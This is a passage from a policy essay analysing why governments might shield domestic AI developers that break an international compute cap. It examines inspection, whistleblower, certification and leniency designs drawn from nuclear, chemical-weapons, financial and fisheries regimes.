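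Washington and Beijing could each punish the other through trade, but Washington has already used part of its leverage. It does not let China buy the most advanced American chips, and in November 2026 it tightened its limits on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. It can now use those restrictions as leverage only by offering to lift them. According to the Straits Times report, Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, so this leverage may shrink only slowly. Washington's tariff threats over European fines in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it would also try to make any penalty on an American developer expensive for whoever imposed it.

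A government that suspects a violation may also prefer to stay silent. Scher and colleagues write that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The United States faced a similar choice in 2004 and decided that Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda mattered more than interviewing A. Q. Khan about his nuclear smuggling network.

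The largest penalty a great power would face for shielding a developer is probably the collapse of the treaty, because its rival could then train AI models without limits. This could deter shielding only if the government believes its rival has been complying. A government that suspects its rival of cheating would expect to lose much less.

### Harm that reaches the home state

AI differs most from the weapons cases in H. Khan's customers mainly endangered countries other than Pakistan, whereas a model that its makers cannot control, or that criminals steal, could do its first damage at home. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform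 people at every task. For a government that took this risk seriously, H alone could exceed L.

But H counts only to the extent that officials believe in it. In November 2026 Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials may also think their own firms are careful and the danger comes from others. A model's danger and value also tend to rise together, since the skill at breaking into computers that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to an intelligence service. A worse breach therefore probably raises both H and L, and it is hard to say which would rise faster.

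A government worried about the model could try to reduce H without exposing the firm, for example by secretly putting its own officials in charge of the project. This might well make the model safer, but it would also move the government from covering up the firm's breach towards committing one itself.

### An illustrative calculation

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. If L is 100, p is 0.2, S is 300 and H is 10, the expected cost of shielding is 0.2 × 300 + 10 = 70. This is less than L, so the government shields the firm. For a great power that others can hardly punish, S might be only 50. The expected cost then falls to 0.2 × 50 + 10 = 20, which makes the incentive to shield far stronger.

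The table shows what happens to each government when one or two of the other values change.

| Change | Ordinary state (S = 300) | Great power (S = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cost 70 against L of 100: shields | Cost 20 against L of 100: shields |
| Discovery twice as likely (p = 0.4) | 130 against 100: punishes | 30 against 100: shields |
| Other developers can replace half the loss (L = 50) | 70 against 50: punishes | 20 against 50: shields |
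| Officials fear serious harm at home (H = 50) | 110 against 100: punishes | 60 against 100: shields |
| Both replacement and fear (L = 50, H = 50) | 110 against 50: punishes | 60 against 50: punishes |

Any one of these changes would make the ordinary state punish its developer. The great power does so only when it can replace the firm and also fears the model. Even if discovery were certain, the great power's loss from shielding the firm would rise to only 60.

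These figures assume that the government keeps the benefit of shielding after others find out. If exposure forced it to give up the benefit, the left-hand side would be 80 instead of 100 in the base case, and both governments would still shield the firm. But if discovery were certain, the great power would no longer shield the firm, because it would have nothing to gain. For an AI developer, it is probably more realistic to assume that the government keeps the benefit, because a great power could admit the breach, fine the company and keep a copy of the model.

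### What the government knew

The discussion so far has assumed that the government learned of the breach only afterwards. But the firm may have deceived its government, or the government may have known and kept silent, or may have asked for the run that broke the limit.

A developer that hides the run is acting like Toshiba Machine, which renamed its milling machine on the export form, or Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to detect a laboratory test. At this stage the government is not shielding anyone, and punishing the firm is relatively easy because no official is implicated. Japan's conduct began to look like shielding only in 1986, when it responded to credible accusations by asking the company about them.

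A government that knows about the run and keeps silent is shielding the developer in the full sense. It resembles Pakistan between 2001, when Musharraf removed Khan to stop further leaks, and late 2003, when the government there opened an investigation. It also resembles China in the years when American officials complained to it about Li. The run is still legally the developer's act, but the state has failed in its own duty to prevent and punish it.

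The longer officials keep silent about a breach, the more they have to hide. Suppose that 40 of the 100 points of L in the base case come from the exposure of officials who knew. When they first heard of the breach, L was only 60, less than the 70 the government would lose by protecting the firm, so it would have done better to punish the firm. A year later L is 100, and the government does better to keep protecting the firm.

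The closest parallel to a government asking a developer for a run that breaks the limit is China's weapons trade in the 1980s and early 1990s, when state companies made the important sales and the government probably made the decisions. The Khan affair would be another parallel if the army directed Khan's sales, as he later claimed. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a run that the government ordered is the state's own act, so the state itself has broken the treaty and there is no separate private breach for it to shield.

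If a state ordered the training run, other governments should make their claim against that state. Treating the run as a private offence would let the state put a few managers on trial and present itself as the injured party, which is more or less what A. Q. Khan's family says Pakistan did with him.

It may be hard to tell whether a government instructed a developer to break the limit or simply said nothing. A defence ministry can fund a developer, tell it how much the country needs to win, and leave it to draw its own conclusions. If the developer then carried out a training run that broke the limit, the run would probably not be an act of the state under the ICJ's effective-control test. If the ministry discovered the run halfway through and told the firm to finish, the rest of the run would be an act of the state. If the ministry merely began using the finished model, the answer is less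 clear, because using the result of a breach is not obviously the same as adopting the breach as one's own.

Much of the research on verification is designed for cases where the state itself cheats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that well-resourced states are trying to defeat the checks. Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed projects by treaty members as one way their proposed agreement could fail. A government that only keeps silent about a developer's violation has an easier task than one running a secret project, since it does not have to hide chips or recruit loyal engineers. Checks that could expose a secret state project might well expose a private training run too, but they might not show who ordered it.

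### Would states enforce the treaty at home?

Some proposals assume that governments would largely enforce the limits on their own developers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that an international agency and its members agree on computing limits, which would "then take legal force in the signatory countries". He does not rely on national enforcement alone, and also wants the hardware to report directly to the agency. Scher and colleagues expect domestic police and intelligence agencies to help locate chips, and believe that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would find the will to act.

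Experience with foreign bribery suggests that writing a limit into law is easier than enforcing it. All parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention had to make foreign bribery a crime, yet about a third of them had never reported a sanction by the end of 2024. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025) describes governments that use AI rules to promote their national interests and companies that sometimes try to capture those rules, neither of which would make a domestic regulator stricter with a national champion.

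The argument that fear would create the will to enforce is stronger, because a large enough H makes a government act without outside pressure, but it holds only if governments are worried enough. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and there is little sign that either is now. Even the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human control of military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA.

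The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is explicitly a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project gives such a scenario only a 3 to 15 percent chance, and puts the chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Friedman objects that the project confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. This seems right about shielding, because two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI while each hopes the other will enforce the cap more strictly.

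Dodge, a scholar at an American defence think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who founded several semiconductor companies, expect China to enforce the treaty selectively. They argue that American firms would obey "more or less" because treaties have the force of law in the United States, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

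China's treatment of Li and its tolerance of North Korean coal shipments support them to some extent. But much of that record shows Beijing failing to police small private traders rather than ordering them to break the rules. Chinese state companies largely stopped the most serious nuclear and missile transfers after Beijing made commitments in the 1990s and 2000. The leadership has also disciplined firms far larger than Li's. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group. The leadership could certainly control a frontier developer if it wanted to. A provincial government might hide a local laboratory's breach from Beijing, but the national government would then not be part of the cover-up.

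Dodge and Hochberg are also too confident about the United States. A treaty cap would bind American developers only if Congress turned it into law and prosecutors enforced it. In 2025 the president paused enforcement of the country's foreign bribery law, partly because he thought it made American companies less competitive. A president could make the same argument against enforcing an AI cap.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, claim more broadly that AI safety agreements would constrain the United States but "never bind illiberal nations", which would use the time to catch up with or overtake it. Part of this argument holds even if every country complies, because a cap holds back the leading country more than the others. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead.

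The claim is weaker as a prediction about cheating. McBride and Thierer say that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, which would apply to the United States as well. They also doubt that states would grant the deep access to models and code that monitoring requires. American companies and officials would probably resist such access too.

The one real asymmetry is probably in p. American courts, journalists, members of Congress, and employees who can resign and speak publicly make it harder to keep a breach quiet in Washington than in Beijing. A federal judge blocked the government's measures against Anthropic within weeks, whereas foreign researchers still cannot confirm whether China imprisoned Li. American breaches would probably come to light more often than Chinese ones. In the illustrative calculation, though, a great power did not punish its developer even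 when discovery was certain, so more exposure would not necessarily make the treaty constrain the United States more.

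## Treaty designs that let inspectors reach the firm without the home government's help

A home government can shield a firm quietly because it usually controls the evidence. In the rule of thumb L > p × S + H, that control keeps p, the chance that others discover the shielding, low. Some treaties are meant to raise p by giving outsiders a right to enter sites, and several proposals would do the same for AI. All of them still depend on the home government, since inspectors need its visas and, if a firm refuses entry, its police. But with inspection rights in place, a government can no longer protect a firm just by not investigating it, which outsiders rarely notice, and has to turn inspectors away.

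### The nuclear inspectors' right to visit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned how far Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had advanced. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997. Each state can choose whether to accept it, and those that do must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places.

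The IAEA decides when to ask for a visit, so no government has to accuse another. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice to visit a location the state has not declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Two hours' notice is enough for some visits to declared nuclear facilities. The agency can ask to take environmental samples at any location it names. If the state cannot grant access there, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

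The state can still limit a visit. It can reject an inspector within three months of the appointment, send its own officials along, and insist on managed access, which means hiding sensitive items from the inspectors' view. The Protocol gives inspectors no general right to question individuals, so when the IAEA wanted to speak to people in Iran in 2005, it had to ask for cooperation beyond what the Protocol formally required. Pakistan could therefore probably have refused interviews with A.Q. Khan even if it had accepted the Protocol.

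Nuclear-armed states have even more freedom to limit inspections. The NPT does not oblige the United States to accept them, and the country agreed to the Protocol voluntarily, with a "National Security Exclusion" that it can invoke at its sole discretion. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the State Department said it would use the exclusion to stop inspectors from taking samples at current and former weapons sites. Under the American law on these visits, reproduced by the legal website CounselStack, inspectors may enter a site only after the US government has given the operator written notice. They may not examine research data unless the Protocol requires it.

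This is a discouraging model for AI because the United States, home to many of the leading developers, is used to deciding alone which sites inspectors may see, and because inspectors of AI firms would most need research data.

A state can also withdraw its consent. Iran began applying the Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and suspended it in February 2021, after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The inspectors lost their access, but the loss was visible to everyone.

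### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a stronger right. Its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any member state to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at an undeclared private plant. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, so an accused government cannot block it with the support of only a few allies. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

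The timetable is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex on verification:

1. The OPCW informs the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
2. Within 36 hours of their landing, the state must bring them to the edge of the site. From there they can record the vehicles that leave and take air and soil samples.
3. Within 108 hours of their landing, the state must let them in. This can be five days after the first notice. At a declared chemical plant, access should take little more than a day.

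Once inspectors are inside, the state may shroud equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. The inspectors' final report must assess how far the state cooperated, including any refusal.

Some of these limits would be much more damaging for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors may check departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars, and an engineer could carry a model out in a pocket. Making a nerve agent can leave residue on pipes and floors that inspectors' samples may pick up, whereas logging off the computers after an illegal training run would hide most of the evidence.

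No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none seems to have done so since. The Convention does not let the OPCW's staff start an investigation on their own, as the Director-General reminded member states in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

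Governments have had occasions to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, when they launched airstrikes instead. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called, as the next step, for an independent OPCW finding on who was responsible.

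Governments seldom explain why they did not make a request, but the rules suggest some reasons. The accuser must set out its evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. It may have to pay some of the costs if the council decides it abused the right. The accused gets several days' warning and can manage inspectors' access, so they may find nothing even at a guilty site, and the accused can then claim they cleared it. It can also request an inspection in return. Member states have used less confrontational procedures to request OPCW missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The unused right may have deterred some breaches, but nobody can measure that.

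A government might also be able to delay a requested inspection just by leaving its paperwork undone. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 OPCW member states had not told the organization where its inspectors should enter their country, and 20 had not given complete information about visas. An AI treaty that relied on one government accusing another might therefore produce very few inspections, so most monitoring would have to be routine and require no accusation.

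### Registers of chips and data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute outlines such monitoring in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. The writers say they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. Like the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the draft would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. A new International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance.

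Every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a data centre declared to the agency. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, so that the agency could watch the move.

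The home state compiles the register, so it could leave out a data centre, but the agency would also monitor the chip factories. Notes on If Anyone Builds It point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines needed to print them. The agency could count chips at the factory and compare the total with the registers, and a developer's home state could not easily alter the factory's figures. This would work less well for chips that firms bought before the treaty, and for China if it builds its own supply chain.

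The count would also have to be very accurate. If a country had 100,000 chips and the agency's figure was off by 1 percent, 1,000 chips could be missing without anyone being sure, which is enough for the run described earlier at four times the cap. Registers are therefore much better at exposing a large secret data centre than a small one.

### Monitoring of training runs

Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, states would report every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it started and hand over the training code. The agency could ask for saved copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. At declared data centres, it would monitor the chips continuously, using resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

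Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the agency could rerun that work at its own facility. Suppose a developer declares that 1,000 chips spent a week answering customers' questions. If the same work takes the agency two days on 1,000 similar chips, the developer's chips could have spent the other five days on something else. The agency could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering questions.

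The most useful rule against shielding would require owners to switch off any chips the agency cannot check, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. A government that kept inspectors waiting would then deprive its own developer of the chips, whereas delay normally helps the side that holds the evidence.

The home state could still obstruct this monitoring by keeping a data centre off the register. The draft also lets the agency vary its methods according to a site's importance for national security, which gives governments a reason to describe their best data centres as sensitive.

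### Inspectors and auditors inside the company

The draft would also let the agency place its own auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories, and interview researchers. This would close the gap the IAEA faced in Iran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise proposes that countries agree to let inspectors interview people who work on AI.

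A small number of people might be enough. David Luan, who then ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. The agency would track where researchers with such skills worked, so it might notice if 40 of them left their jobs for a guarded site. This would intrude heavily on people who had done nothing wrong, and the draft asks only that the agency keep as much of the information confidential as possible.

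A government could coach the researchers, put an official in the room or threaten to prosecute anyone who revealed a secret, but it would find it harder to keep 40 coached accounts consistent if inspectors questioned the researchers separately. The agency would also have to employ the auditors itself. The outside auditors that six American companies promised in the White House accord would help a foreign government only if they were free to report abroad.

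### Protected reporting by employees

Employees can report what inspectors miss. Scher and colleagues say insiders could reveal violations such as unmonitored training runs, undeclared groups of chips and banned research, and expect some to come forward because they fear the technology. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, an employee, contractor, supplier or official could take evidence directly to the agency or to another government. States would have to prevent retaliation against these people and their families, and offer them asylum. Any confidentiality agreement that forbade such a report would be void, and mistreating a whistleblower would break the treaty.

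Where whistleblowers send their reports matters as much as how well they are protected, as the Toshiba Machine insider's letter showed. The draft allows people to bypass their own government, but it also directs states to set up domestic channels linked to the agency's. An employee who used a domestic channel might be reporting to the officials who were protecting the firm.

Baker and colleagues warn that a government might block or alter a whistleblower's messages as well as punish the sender. They suggest that employees visit a building the inspecting side has physically secured. If every employee goes and all visits last the same length of time, the government cannot tell who talked. This would be feasible for a few hundred engineers, but hardly for TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 staff.

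Better protection for whistleblowers could make reporting much more likely. In the earlier example of 200 employees who know about a breach, the chance that at least one reports it within a year was about 18 percent. If protection tripled each person's chance of reporting, that figure would rise to about 45 percent. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but concede that governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

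### A challenge inspection for AI

The draft treaty includes challenge inspections too, but makes some of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules stricter and others looser. The agency's council could propose an inspection based on its own analysis, without waiting for a government's accusation. The accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site.

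Under the draft, however, a majority of the 15 council members would have to approve each inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it, so abstentions cannot block it as they could under the draft. The United States and China would both have permanent seats, and the draft does not bar an accused government from voting, so either could stop an inspection if seven other members also failed to support it. The accused state would also have a say over which inspectors came. Combining the draft's 24-hour deadline with the Convention's voting rule would make it much harder for a powerful government to protect its firm.

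### Data centres in another country

A data centre is subject to the law of the country where it stands. If an American developer trained a model in Norway, the Norwegian authorities could enter the building, seize machines, question the local staff and check the site's electricity use. Washington could complain but could not keep them out. A foreign data centre therefore gives a second government access to evidence that the home government would otherwise control.

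A country hosting a foreign firm's data centre might see the machines and the power bill without learning what the chips computed, especially if the engineers worked remotely and encrypted their data. If it had competed for the investment, it might also be reluctant to lose it. A developer that planned to break the cap would probably choose a site at home, so foreign data centres are more likely to expose a firm that drifted over a limit or had too few chips at home.

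On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened a tax that could reduce this access. He said American companies that built AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", not that he wanted to hide anything from foreign regulators. He gave no details of enforcement and said he had not yet told his own officials, so the tax may never be imposed. If it were, and companies built at home instead, fewer governments would be able to inspect American developers.

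A rule that Washington issued four days earlier could have a similar effect on Chinese developers, some of which rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Gulf News reported that data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. American officials may learn more about Chinese companies' work from the licence applications. But if the companies move their training to China instead, neither Washington nor the Southeast Asian governments will see it.

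A treaty could give inspectors access through the countries where a firm's chips are located. Under the draft, the agency would monitor chips in member states even when a customer from a non-member country rented them. Members could also require some of each developer's largest data centres to be in another member state. Neither great power would readily accept this requirement, since it would put the most valuable machines within reach of foreign police.

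### Secrets, spies and military models

Companies would object that inspectors could leak their trade secrets, as nuclear firms also feared. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those excluded for national security, partly to show that inspection would not put other countries' industries at a commercial disadvantage. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* calls this offer critical to persuading countries such as West Germany and Japan to accept the NPT. If inspectors visited every leading developer on equal terms, no company would face a burden that its rivals escaped, although a leak would still do the most harm to the company with the most valuable secrets.

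Espionage is a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear plants, because a copied model works at once, while a stolen centrifuge drawing takes years of engineering to use. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. The Additional Protocol lets a state reject inspectors, normally when the IAEA appoints them and before anyone knows which site they will visit. An AI treaty should copy this timing, because a government that can reject inspectors after an accusation can use its objections to delay the inspection.

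*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, describes this conflict between transparency and security as a major obstacle to agreements on advanced AI. It proposes that states build AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a treaty. This might reduce the need to watch how governments use their agents. It would do little about a developer that secretly trained a model over the cap, and other states would still need a way to check that the agents refuse such instructions.

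Military models are the hardest case. If a treaty contained something like the American national security exclusion, a government could protect a developer by giving it a defence contract and declaring its data centre off limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a state that hides something for security reasons must still address inspectors' concerns in another way. At a military data centre, for example, inspectors might count chips and measure power use without seeing any code. This would show whether the site was large enough for a forbidden training run, but not whether one had taken place.

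Inspectors depend on the host government for visas, transport and safety. Permanent inspectors and equipment that sends its readings straight to the agency would reduce this dependence, since the host could not delay inspectors who were already there. The government could still expel the inspectors or cut the connection, but other states would know within hours.

### What a higher chance of discovery changes

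In the earlier example, with p at 0.2, the ordinary state would lose 70 by shielding the firm and 100 by punishing it, so it would shield the firm. If inspection rights raised p to 0.5, the loss from shielding would rise to 0.5 × 300 + 10 = 160, and punishing the firm would become the better choice. The government would switch from shielding to punishing once p passed 0.3.

A value of 0.5 is ambitious but not absurd. If chip registers, monitoring and employees each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing the shielding, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Two such sources would be enough to exceed 0.3. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government could weaken all three sources at once by moving a project to a secret site with hand-picked staff.

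For a great power with S = 50, the cost at p = 0.5 would be only 0.5 × 50 + 10 = 35, so it would still shield the firm. But if exposure also forces the government to give up the benefit, for instance because inspectors make sure the developer deletes the model, the great power stops shielding once p exceeds 0.6. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let the council order a state to surrender AI hardware after a violation, but the agency could not take it from Washington or Beijing by force.

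## Treaty designs that make protecting a firm cost more than punishing it

In the running example, raising p, the chance of discovery, to 0.5 did not change a great power's choice, because it would still lose only 35 by shielding its developer, compared with 100 by punishing it. A treaty can also change S, the penalty for shielding, and L, the loss from holding the firm to account. Governments have tried to change both in other fields, though mostly against states much weaker than the United States or China.

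### Taking a case away from a home state that fakes it

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and similar offences under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Under the genuine-proceedings test in Article 17, the court must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. A state counts as unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the accused. It also counts as unwilling if its proceedings are unjustifiably delayed, or are not independent or impartial, in a way that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the accused to justice. Another article applies the same idea to finished trials, so a sham acquittal does not protect the accused from trial at the court. The EU's post-Volkswagen car rules have no exception for sham proceedings.

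Home states have sometimes kept their cases. In 2013 the ICC's judges let Libya try Abdullah al-Senussi, Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief, because they found its proceedings genuine. Two years later a Tripoli court sentenced him to death after a trial that UN human rights officials criticised. This test of genuineness is therefore a poor safeguard against proceedings that are too harsh.

A British case came closer to shielding. In December 2020 the ICC's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, reported a reasonable basis to believe that British soldiers had abused detainees in Iraq. British investigators had examined thousands of allegations, but no prosecution had followed. She still closed her examination after more than six years because she could not establish that the authorities had meant to shield the soldiers. Closing it may have been right, since honest investigations of old events often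 end without charges. But if a prosecutor with that much time and material could not prove an intent to shield, a treaty partner with a few satellite images of a data centre is unlikely to prove one.

An AI treaty should put the burden of proof on the home state. The state could have, say, 60 days to secure the training logs, question the engineers and share the file with the treaty's agency. If it did so, it would keep the case and choose a punishment within an agreed range. Otherwise the agency would decide whether the firm had broken the cap and set the penalty. The agency could not arrest an engineer in California or Hangzhou, but other members could collect a fine from the firm's revenue and property on their territory. Such fines would do little against a developer with no business abroad.

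Much depends on who judges violations. The If Anyone Builds It draft would have the council that approves inspections also decide by majority whether a state has violated the treaty, and its diplomats would probably vote with their allies. A panel of judges and engineers, drawn from a standing list and excluding nationals of the accuser and the accused, would be more credible. The treaty could still let the council overturn a finding, but only by a large majority, so that one powerful member could not block the finding alone.

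A government could stage a sham trial by charging the firm with filing a false form instead of training an illegal model, blaming one manager, holding the hearings in secret on security grounds, or waiting until the model was obsolete. Some of these tactics are hard to tell from honest failures. For example, Japan brought only narrow charges against Toshiba Machine because the time limit for broader ones had expired. A treaty could set minimum time limits for prosecution and tie the minimum penalty to the firm's gains. It could also let the panel treat a refusal to open the file as a failure to investigate, which would remove most of the benefit of secret hearings.

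A working test of this kind both adds to S and removes the benefit of shielding when a government loses the case after a sham.

### Lists, warning cards and certified jurisdictions

A second design punishes a whole country for tolerating a breach. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and checks whether each country has the required laws and whether they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". The FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The true effect may be smaller, since listed countries often have other problems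 that put investors off.

Pakistan was on the FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022. For years it had repeatedly detained and released Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In February 2020, shortly before an FATF meeting, a court in Lahore convicted him of terrorist financing. The timing does not prove that the list caused the conviction, but Pakistan risked losing the confidence of foreign banks over Saeed, whereas in A.Q. Khan's case it had to satisfy only one ally that needed its help.

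The EU applies a similar idea to fishing. Since 2010 it has been able to give a "yellow card" to a country that tolerates illegal fishing. If nothing improves, it can give a "red card", which bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels. South Korea received a yellow card in November 2013, tightened its law on distant-water fishing and had the card lifted in April 2015. Thailand rewrote its fisheries law and had its yellow card lifted in 2019, after almost four years.

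Both systems are weaker against powerful states. FATF members decide by consensus. They suspended Russia in February 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked them to. By the end of 2025 the EU had not given a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. Trade is an obvious reason, though there may be others.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not firms. National regulators would license developers, large data centres and the training of models above a threshold such as 10^24 operations. The organisation would judge whether each state had adopted the common standards and could reliably enforce them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short version of the plan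 from the AI policy research centre GovAI, lists failure to enforce as a ground for refusing a certificate. A government that passed the right law but never used it could therefore lose its certificate, a consequence the OPCW cannot directly impose.

Members would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting chips and models to them. Trager and colleagues point to similar practices in aviation and shipping. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries whose regulators fall short of international standards. Ports can detain or turn away ships from states that do not meet International Maritime Organization rules.

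The plan's most useful feature is that members must write these trade restrictions into their own law to be certified. Normally each government hopes another will bear the cost of punishing an offender, as European governments might hope Washington would deal with Beijing. Under this rule the punishment happens by default, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that a small group of core states would need more political will to launch this version than a looser one.

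Penalties on a whole jurisdiction also change the politics inside it. If the United States lost its certificate because it protected one developer, its other AI companies would lose customers abroad and have a strong reason to lobby against the protection. In the Toshiba affair, by contrast, American companies lobbied to soften the sanctions because they needed Toshiba's products.

Certification has several weaknesses as a remedy for shielding:

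- The organisation would mostly see what national regulators showed it. It would monitor firms directly only where the home state asked for this, so p could stay low unless the treaty also gave inspectors their own access. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared self-inspection to a lift certified by the owner of the house.
- The plan covers only civilian AI, which leaves the same military loophole as a national security exclusion in an inspection treaty.
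- Software crosses borders more easily than fish. If companies everywhere use AI to design products and write code, customs officers will struggle to tell which goods contain work by an uncertified model.
- If a state with a large market left, others might drop the mandatory restrictions too. Trager and colleagues warn that a few such departures could start a cascade that weakens the agreement or ends it.

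### Leniency for a government that reports early

The other approach is to encourage honest reporting through a leniency rule. A government that finds a breach by its own firm and reports it within a set time faces a smaller penalty, which the treaty fixes in advance.

South Korea's experience in 2004 is a rough precedent for a government admitting its scientists' breach and facing few consequences. That August it told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier, some of it to 77 percent. The government said it had not known. The amount, about 0.2 grams, was far too small for a bomb. In November the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council, and South Korea kept its large nuclear industry. The disclosure was partly prompted by inspectors' existing interest in the laboratory and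 South Korea's recent acceptance of the Additional Protocol. Critics also suspected that South Korea was treated leniently because it was an American ally.

To see how leniency could work for AI, suppose that L is 100 and that no official is implicated. Losing the forbidden model accounts for 30 points, a long closure of the developer for 45, and the exposure of its secrets to foreigners for 25. Requiring a short pause instead of closure might reduce the 45 to 15. Having a small vetted team examine the files and report only whether the run exceeded the cap might reduce the 25 to 15. L would then be 60. Even without better inspections, an ordinary state would still lose 70 by shielding the developer, so it would now do better to report the breach.

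The treaty should fix the size of the penalty in advance. Otherwise, a government deciding whether to report has to guess what its partners will demand. If they could demand anything from a fine to the surrender of its data centres, a cautious minister would plan for the harshest outcome.

The If Anyone Builds It draft contains part of such a rule. A state that discovers a training run above the cap must report and pause it, possibly only briefly, and may resume it only with the agency's approval. But two other clauses make reporting riskier. Any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, even if the cause was an engineer miscounting the operations. If the agency finds a violation, it must also give every member enough information to judge the matter, which could pass details of an American training run to Chinese officials, or the reverse.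 A lenient treaty would treat a promptly reported overrun as an accident unless the evidence suggested otherwise, and would let a neutral panel see the details on the members' behalf.

Leniency must also leave the breach unprofitable. If a forbidden model were worth 50 to a developer and the reduced penalty were 20, the firm could break the cap, report itself and still gain 30. The developer must therefore delete the model, and inspectors must check that nobody kept a copy. The reduced penalty should also no longer be available once the agency has opened an inquiry, or governments would wait to see whether anyone noticed the breach before reporting it.

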